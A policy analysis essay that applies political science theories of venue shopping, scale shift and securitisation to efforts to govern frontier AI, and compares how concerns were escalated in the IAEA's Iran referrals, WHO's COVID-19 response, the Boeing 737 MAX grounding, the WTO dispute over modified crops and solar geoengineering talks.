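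In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and pointed out that the employees were asking for preparation, with no change of pace for now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind.

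The available evidence suggests that the US government received the letter but took it no further, and no direct reply is known. In September Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents deals with warning each other, not with controlling the pace of development.

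The concern behind the letter has also drawn some attention in Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is expanding a federal bill to include disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. That would be a domestic law, but the signatories had asked for an international effort.

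### Who widens a dispute, and where they take it

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose outcome depends on whether the crowd joins in. The losing side has a reason to draw bystanders in, and the winning side wants them to stay out, because newcomers can change the balance. He thought the same was true of levels of government, since keeping a conflict local limits the number of people involved and making it national increases it.

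This predicts that people who lose an argument about safety inside a frontier AI company will take it outside. Meta fits the prediction well. The company's head wants to press on with AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times, and some of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier".

Amodei's case is harder to explain because he runs his company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests one answer in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. A chief executive can therefore get his way inside the company and still have no control over the pace of development. A less generous explanation is that leading companies want rules that would hold back their rivals. Schattschneider's theory cannot distinguish between the two explanations,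 because either motive gives a company a reason to involve the government.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe venue shopping, the search for an institution more likely to side with you. Their best-known example is American nuclear power, which a small group of officials, legislators and companies controlled for years and presented as technical progress. Opponents took the issue to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, which treated it as a question of safety. Each new venue made the industry look more dangerous, which drew in more venues.

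Campaigners who get nowhere with AI as technology policy can therefore be expected to present it as a different kind of issue and take it to a body that handles that issue. The Red Lines organisers did look for several venues at once, naming the G7, the February 2026 AI summit in India, the UN Scientific Panel, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the General Assembly. Türk's intervention also fits, because he presented safety limits as a human rights question.

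The campaign achieved little. The organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the Indian summit, but they report no endorsement from the summit in their own account of the year. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July, where Guterres called for worldwide controls. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* gives May 2027 as the date of the next meeting, five months after the campaign's deadline. The bodies most willing to listen cannot give orders to developers or states. The nuclear campaigners Baumgartner and Jones describe had an easier time because American courts and state regulators could stop a power plant.

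### From separate disputes to one campaign

Sidney Tarrow's *The New Transnational Activism* (2005) describes scale shift, the process by which a dispute moves to a different level and changes on the way. Somebody has to connect groups that had little to do with each other and persuade them that their complaints have a common cause. As the coalition grows, it broadens its demands and aims them at a different target. Disputes can also move downwards, as when an international campaign turns into local protests.

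On this account, many separate disputes about AI should merge into a few general demands on governments. The Red Lines campaign, for example, groups together autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and self-copying AI systems. Its individual signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The organisations that signed include a Bangladeshi network of community media groups and Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

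The campaign endorses no particular red line, partly because a coalition this wide has trouble agreeing on details. A government can praise the idea of red lines without accepting any specific limit. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop they held. They take this as a sign of possible agreement, but the workshops probably attracted people who already thought in those terms.

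A precise demand does not guarantee success either. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for binding limits for years. In November 2026, UN talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and said that most states supported work towards a treaty.

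### Pressure from abroad and whether it can work

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a more roundabout route in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They called it the boomerang pattern, because the pressure leaves a country and then comes back:

1. A group inside a country asks its government to change something, and the government refuses or silences it.
2. The group takes its evidence to allies abroad, such as foreign campaigners.
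3. The allies persuade other governments or an international organisation to act.
4. Those bodies put pressure on the government that refused.

Under Argentina's military junta of 1976 to 1983, relatives of people the security forces had abducted got no help from the courts, so they passed their testimony to human rights organisations abroad. The United States cut military aid, and the number of disappearances fell.

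The final step works only if the government has something to lose. Keck and Sikkink distinguish material leverage, such as aid or trade, from moral leverage, which depends on a government caring about its reputation. They also found that campaigners do better when they can hold a government to a promise it has already made. Harm also makes a stronger case when it is bodily, falls on vulnerable people and has an obvious culprit than when it is diffuse or technical. Most warnings about frontier AI make the weaker case because they concern harm that has not happened yet.

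If the pattern holds for frontier AI, researchers who cannot move the US or Chinese government will seek help from the UN or Europe. The Red Lines campaign partly fits, since American researchers signed an appeal timed for a UN meeting and UN officials took up the cause. But no government then pressed the United States hard enough to make it reconsider, and judging by Trump's speech, the attempt may even have given him something to campaign against.

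#### The United States

The pattern's first step does not fit American critics of AI companies, who still have options at home. State legislatures keep passing AI laws, and in November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A Californian who wants stricter rules has better prospects in Sacramento or Washington than at the UN.

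Campaigners also have little moral leverage, because it is hard to embarrass a government for ignoring global rules when its president boasts of rejecting them. The Red Lines organisers list Vice President JD Vance among leaders who support binding international guardrails, but that is difficult to reconcile with Trump's speech. They have stronger evidence of support on nuclear weapons, where the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use them, though that promise covers only a small part of what the campaign wants.

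Economic pressure works better on American companies than on their government. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Restricting market access this way could change a developer's behavior without Trump's agreement, though he could retaliate on the company's behalf. It would also fit Guterres's demand, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), that the companies themselves be held accountable.

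#### China

China presents nearly the opposite problem. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News reported, and other governments can quote that back to Beijing. But a boomerang requires someone inside the country willing to defy the government and ask for outside help. The Chinese signatories of the Red Lines call include the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and professors at Tsinghua University. They look more like well-placed advisers than silenced critics, so any influence they have in Beijing would not come through outside pressure.

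Chinese developers want American chips, which gives outsiders some leverage. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Washington could in principle make such sales depend on how Chinese companies test and secure their models, but the debate in Congress is about denying China the chips, and one bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced ones. An unconditional ban might slow Chinese developers down, but it would give them no reason to make their models safer. Beijing would also have good reason to suspect the motive behind any American demand for better testing or security, because the US is China's main rival.

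The boomerang pattern is therefore a poor guide to influencing either home state, though it better describes what Europe can do to a company with European customers.

### Governments between two sets of negotiations

Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) explains why a government might reject an agreement that would benefit its country, or accept one that its rivals want. A national leader bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with legislators and interest groups at home, which Putnam called a two-level game. The agreements that could win enough support at home make up the leader's "win-set". An international deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

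Campaigners can help by enlarging the win-set, for instance by showing that a group expected to oppose a deal would accept it. "Pacing the Frontier" was an attempt at this. A president who negotiated limits on automated AI research would normally expect the companies to object, but more than a thousand of their employees, including some of their leaders, said in advance that they wanted the means to impose such limits.

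It still did not lead to negotiations. Putnam's theory allows for this, because the leader who conducts the talks can refuse a deal even if it would win approval at home. Trump's statements in September suggest that he is the obstacle.

A different president would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 voted, the 56 Democrats who take their seats in January would need 11 Republicans to join them. American presidents often avoid this vote by making executive agreements, which a successor can abandon more easily than a treaty.

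A small win-set can also help in bargaining. An American negotiator could tell China that the Senate would never accept a particular inspection rule, and China might then give way on it. Foreign negotiators have to guess whether such a claim is true.

### Presenting AI as a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and an audience accepts that claim. Acceptance allows measures that would normally seem unacceptable, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary procedures. If the audience is unconvinced, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

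People who want action on frontier AI are therefore likely to describe it as a danger to humanity, and their success is likely to depend on who believes them. The Red Lines call, for example, warns of "unprecedented dangers", says that control may soon become difficult, and gives governments 15 months to agree. Guterres and Türk were receptive, but the United States, which has authority over most of the leading companies, was not.

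American officials reject global control of AI, but they have accepted a narrower version of the threat and will stop a product when they see a danger to national security. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding similar capabilities in it. These are drastic steps against companies that Trump says he wants to encourage.

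That should worry campaigners as well as encourage them. Security officials can act fast, but they tend to share little with the public or with other countries. Supporters of rapid development can also point to a threat, that of losing the technological race to China. Wæver generally preferred to keep issues out of the security category and deal with them through ordinary politics. Some American legislators are trying to combine the language of security with ordinary politics. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the summer's incidents a "warning shot", but they had dealt with the danger by passing ordinary state laws.

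### The fight over replacing state AI laws

Companies and governments also try to move disputes to levels where they expect a more favorable outcome. In the United States, they have spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to replace state AI laws with a single federal rule. A valid federal law can override state law on the same subject, which American lawyers call pre-emption.

Powerful companies want to move this dispute from the states to Congress, although Schattschneider would expect them to keep a conflict small. A dispute in Congress would cover more territory, but it would give their opponents fewer places to win than fifty state legislatures do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has been fighting state bills one at a time. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to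 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI law. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

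The administration has also pressured state legislators directly. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

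The most important proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 30 days, a state could keep its 15-day deadline, which the original version would cancel. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

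Supporters of pre-emption say that conflicting state rules waste money and slow companies down. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that they could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, cited laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they can use to do so. He added that the costs fall hardest on small businesses (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the adoption figures are CCIA's own assumptions.

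These arguments are stronger for consumer laws than for frontier ones. A small business won't train a model with 10^26 operations, so neither the Utah bill nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered it. The largest developers could meet several reporting deadlines without much trouble, but incompatible safety standards would be a real problem for them.

Opponents reply that states acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said at the same debate that states can test ideas for Congress to build on. He objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

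Fiefia also accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a significant concession because most risks from frontier models do, and it makes a single federal rule for frontier developers reasonable, provided that the rule replaces state laws with substantive requirements. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June came closer to such a rule than the executive order did. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but also required safety plans and independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Its main weakness was that the transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them.

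The administration wants AI governed by the federal government, which it controls, rather than by the states or the UN. It says fifty sets of state rules are too many, and it opposes global control by the UN. Its opponents also favor the level that suits them, defending state laws now while hoping for a strong federal law later.

The election has changed which level of government is more receptive. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, enough to block a weak federal rule that overrides the states. To pass a law of their own, they would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and still more to override a Trump veto. The state laws will stay in force until one side gets past those obstacles or a court strikes the laws down.

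## How escalation has worked in nuclear safeguards, health, aviation, biotechnology and climate intervention

People who want limits on frontier AI have had to search for a body willing to take up their concern. In older regulated fields, governments have often agreed in advance who must report what to whom, and decades of practice show how well these procedures work when a powerful country does not want to cooperate. The results vary widely. Concern about an aircraft led to its worldwide grounding within three days of a crash, while a proposal to study dimming sunlight failed twice at the UN.

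### Nuclear safeguards and Iran's two referrals

The IAEA, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes as the model for an AI agency, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks are known as safeguards. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lays down what happens when a country breaks the rules:

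1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
3. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to put things right at once.
4. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can impose only mild penalties itself. It can cut off assistance, ask for nuclear material back and suspend a member's rights, so any serious pressure has to come from the UN Security Council.

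The Statute does not define non-compliance, and Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, found no accepted definition elsewhere. He takes it to mean a breach of something essential to the agreement's purpose. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a country without proof of a weapons programme, if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. A government therefore can't avoid a referral simply by keeping inspectors out. Carlson thinks the Board still needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, and has to look into any reasonable explanation the country offers.

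In Iran's case, an exile group raised the concern at a press conference in August 2002, where it named nuclear facilities that Iran had not declared. Some of its claims proved accurate, and the US government already knew about some of the activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Inspectors visited the sites in February 2003. The Board could have referred Iran that autumn but held off when Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend uranium enrichment.

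The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, but didn't refer it to the Security Council. The Board put off the referral again in November to give diplomacy another chance, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research. The Board then voted 27 to 3 on 4 February to report Iran, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*. Two days later, three and a half years after the concern was first raised, the UN secretary-general sent the file to the Security Council (United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006)).

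The Council used its power to bind Iran. Between 2006 and 2010 it adopted six resolutions, first ordering Iran to halt certain activities and then imposing sanctions when it refused. Iran ignored most of their requirements. Soon after the referral, Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, so the IAEA knew less about Iran's programme after escalating the case than before.

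On the outcome scale, this was a decision without compliance until Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal with six powers. UN sanctions probably helped, though American and European restrictions on oil and banking did more damage to Iran's economy. The Congressional Research Service notes that official reports found that Iran kept to the deal until July 2019. The United States had left the deal in 2018.

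The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual way around the Security Council veto, called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto favoured the complaining participant. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in August 2025. China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, but Middle East Eye reported that their draft fell short of the nine votes it needed.

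The sanctions formally returned in September 2025, but China and Russia maintain that they expired permanently that October. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the two countries have since blocked updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts that should monitor the sanctions. The committee in charge works by consensus and has no chair. Snapback restored the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, but those members can still obstruct implementation.

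The second referral went worse for the countries behind it. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board did not vote to report Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, and by then it also had to deal with Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran says safe access is "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

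Russia and China had supported the 2006 referral but opposed this one. Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed an American draft on extending UN monitoring of the sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, it needed a vote to adopt its agenda. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access to its nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the Council was shielding the countries that had attacked Iran (NDTV, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*).

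In November Iran told the IAEA that inspections would not resume while the United States threatened to attack (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). The agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The Security Council has so far only discussed the second referral.

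Carlson counts six countries that the Board had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* concludes that none of its cases followed the process in the Statute. Findlay thinks creative diplomacy matters more than a fixed formula, while Carlson wants the agency and its members to agree on what the main terms mean. Flexibility allowed the Board to hold off in 2003 while European governments negotiated a suspension. It also left the Board open to charges of favouritism when it made no finding of non-compliance in 2004 against South Korea, an American ally whose scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium.

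### Disease outbreaks and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set much tighter deadlines. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event qualifies. Annex 2 of the regulations contains the test. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza always qualifies. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, regard this list as the clearest precedent for a trigger that does not depend on how much harm has already occurred. For other events, officials answer four questions:

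1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four assessment questions is yes. Suppose that a hospital near an international airport admits a dozen people with pneumonia whose cause no test can identify. Even if nobody has died, the government must notify WHO because the event is unusual and the disease could spread abroad.

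WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as press reports. It then asks the government concerned to verify the information and give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. The director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of experts. The affected country cannot block this decision, because states delegated it to the director-general. After a declaration, however, WHO can issue only recommendations.

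Doctors in Wuhan raised concerns about COVID-19 in late December 2019. On 30 December, internal notices from the city's health commission leaked online, and ProMED, a mailing list for disease alerts, picked them up. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from ProMED and from a public statement on the commission's website. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, a day late. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had warned colleagues in a private chat.

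Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day, with fewer than 100 known cases outside China. WHO took 30 days to go from its first information to a formal decision, whereas Iran's nuclear case took three and a half years just to reach the Security Council.

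In 2021, an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response to COVID-19. It thought that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier, but it was more critical of governments, because too many had spent February 2020 waiting to see what would happen. Many had also closed their borders to travellers from China against WHO's advice. The concern was escalated far enough for WHO to declare an emergency, but most countries felt free to ignore the advice that came with it.

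WHO also depended on China for evidence about where the virus came from. The regulations give WHO no right to enter a country, and an international team did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. The director-general said afterwards that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021, China rejected his plan for a second round of studies.

Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South African scientists alerted the world to the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans give health ministers a reason to delay future reports, even though the regulations forbid it.

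Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They allow WHO's director-general to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than before. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. A new committee of states helps countries carry out the regulations but cannot punish those that fail to. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. The amendments may improve coordination, but they do not fix the main weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed, because WHO still cannot inspect an outbreak without permission or make other governments respond to it.

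### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

No global body can ground an aircraft. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country controls its own airspace and normally accepts other countries' safety certificates. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets standards for those certificates but does not enforce them against manufacturers. Most regulators have therefore relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge the safety of Boeing aircraft.

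A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. That December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate a year later from a congressional committee.

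On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators abroad then grounded the aircraft type without waiting for the FAA.

| March 2019 | Outside the United States | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 10 | Ethiopian Airlines stops flying its remaining 737 MAX aircraft | Prepares to join the investigation |
| Monday 11 | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft | Assures other regulators that it is airworthy |
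| Tuesday 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and others close their airspace to it; the EU's aviation safety agency does the same that evening | Says that its review gives no basis for a grounding |
| Wednesday 13 | Canada follows, citing satellite tracking data | Grounds the aircraft a few hours later |

No treaty said how many crashes should lead to a grounding, so each regulator decided for itself. The case moved up only one level, from national authorities to the EU's agency, which had the legal power to suspend flights throughout the Union and did so in less than a day. Most of the pressure on the FAA came from regulators at its own level.

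The satellite data mattered because it came from neither Boeing nor the FAA. It showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived in much the same way as the Lion Air one. Ethiopia also sent the flight recorders to France for analysis instead of to the United States. It could do this because Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention puts the country where a crash happens in charge of the investigation. Gomez and colleagues point out that the annex also requires investigations of near-misses, and that pilots and airlines are less afraid to report near-misses because these investigations are not meant to assign blame.

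Both the satellite data and the foreign groundings probably influenced the FAA, though it is hard to say how much the groundings mattered. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, insisted that the agency followed data, and it did change its position once the satellite tracks were available. But by Wednesday the aircraft could not fly in China or Europe, and the FAA would have had to explain why it alone still defended the plane.

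Full compliance with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX came three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but foreign regulators had lost confidence in the FAA and no longer accepted its word. The EU's agency waited until January 2021, after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until 2023.

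### Modified crops at the World Trade Organization

Governments can also escalate a dispute to defeat a concern. In the late 1990s, several European governments worried that genetically modified crops might harm health or the environment. EU law allowed a member state to ban an approved crop provisionally if it had good reason to think the crop was dangerous. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, and five other countries adopted their own bans. In June 1999, five governments declared they would block all new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU approved no new modified crops or foods of the kind in dispute for several years.

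The EU's scientific committees reviewed the national bans and found no evidence to support them. The Commission wanted the bans lifted, but in June 2005 the member states voted by a large majority to keep them. The concern had therefore reached the regional level, where political support for the bans outweighed the scientific advice.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers grew genetically modified crops, took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO member cannot veto a case against itself, and a panel's ruling becomes binding unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on plant and animal health requires a country that restricts trade on such grounds to base the restriction on a scientific assessment of the risk, so the complainants did not need to show that the crops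 were safe.

In September 2006, the panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" by halting approvals and that the national bans were not based on risk assessments. The agreement permits temporary measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel decided that this exception could not apply because the EU's own committees had already assessed these crops. It expressly declined to say whether modified crops in general were safe.

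The EU had cited the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the international movement of modified organisms that takes a more cautious view of scientific uncertainty. The panel did not have to take the protocol into account because none of the three complainants had ratified it. Europeans had obtained a treaty that reflected their concern, but they could not use it against the countries that mattered most.

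A binding ruling came nine years after Austria's ban and went against the governments that had raised the concern, but its practical effect on them was limited. The EU had started approving crops again in 2004, before the ruling, but several national bans stayed in place. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 and then suspended the request. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could refuse to grow a genetically modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farming policy, and more than half of them did.

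Supporters of the ruling can fairly say that it protected companies and farmers from bans that the EU's own scientists considered unfounded. Critics reply that the governments had asked how much uncertainty a society should accept, a question that a trade panel was never going to answer. Both views depend on which body heard the dispute, and a government that adopts a precautionary rule without evidence risks letting someone else choose that body.

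### Solar radiation modification at the UN Environment Assembly

Solar radiation modification means reflecting some sunlight into space to cool the planet, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might reduce some of the damage from climate change, but it could also alter rainfall far from the country that tried it, and temperatures could rise quickly if the spraying stopped suddenly. No international body has clear responsibility for it.

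Switzerland raised the concern at the UN Environment Assembly, a body open to all UN members, in March 2019. With about ten other countries, it proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess the technology, how governments might control it, and methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition and preferred to leave the science to the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Governments also disagreed about whether the text should call for precaution. The Assembly works by consensus, and Switzerland withdrew the draft before the session ended.

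A second attempt, a Swiss draft in February 2024, dealt only with solar radiation modification and asked for a group of experts to examine its risks and uses. African governments, supported by some Latin American and Pacific states, feared that an official study would make the technology respectable, and wanted the text to favour an agreement not to use it. The United States and others would not accept that. Negotiators reduced the draft to a request to collect existing information in one place, but could not agree on that either.

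Five years of effort produced two discussions and no decision. There was no agreed trigger for escalating the concern, since nobody had deployed the technology on a large scale and no treaty specified what kind of test would count as one. Any decision by the Assembly would have been only a recommendation. Most importantly, the countries that were worried wanted opposite things, because some thought more knowledge would reduce the danger and others thought the research itself was dangerous.

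Local objections have had more effect. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, objected to a Harvard University team's plan to test a research balloon over Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. In January 2023, after an American start-up had released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. In both cases, unlike Switzerland's in Nairobi, there was a specific event and someone with the authority to stop it.

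### Conditions that separate success from stall

The cases suggest five conditions that help a concern to get beyond discussion:

1. Governments agreed in advance what kind of event the body must take up.
2. Somebody other than the accused can supply information about what happened.
3. The body's mandate covers the risk itself, and not just a neighbouring subject such as trade.
4. The accused and its allies cannot block the decision.
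5. The home state consents, or there is a lever that works without its consent, such as access to a market or an airspace.

Iran appears twice in the table because its two referrals went very differently. In the Iranian and COVID-19 cases, the state under scrutiny takes the place of the home state.

| Case | Agreed trigger | Independent information | Mandate | Decision the accused cannot block | Consent or lever | Furthest point reached |
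|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2006 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No, but nobody used a veto | Sanctions, slowly | Decided |
| Iran, 2026 | Partly | Little since June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Discussed |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Decided |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, control of airspace | Complied with |
| Modified crops | Yes, but the bans did not meet it | Yes | No, only trade | Yes | Yes, control of their own fields | Decided, against the concern |
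| Solar radiation modification | No | No event to investigate | Recommendations only | No | No | Discussed |

An agreed trigger brings a case to a body sooner, but it cannot make up for the body having no way to get governments to act. The health regulations have the most precise trigger, and it produced a quick declaration that governments largely ignored. The 737 MAX case escalated furthest, even though there was no agreed trigger for a grounding.

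The two Iranian referrals are the best comparison, because the accused state, the agency and the article of the Statute were the same. By 2026 Russia and China had changed sides, and the inspectors had lost access to the most important sites. The conditions predict a worse result, and the result was worse. But Iran had also been through two wars between the referrals, and its government had seen that cooperating with inspectors did not prevent an attack. Any of these changes could explain its refusal.

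Five cases are too few to test five conditions, and several conditions were present or absent together, so it is impossible to tell which ones mattered. The only case that ended in full compliance involved a company's product, two crashes that killed 346 people, and a remedy that regulators could reverse later. Any of those features might matter more than the lever. The cases are also all well known, so they exclude concerns that a junior official shelved. A study of those failures might point to quite different conditions, such as protection for the person who first speaks up.

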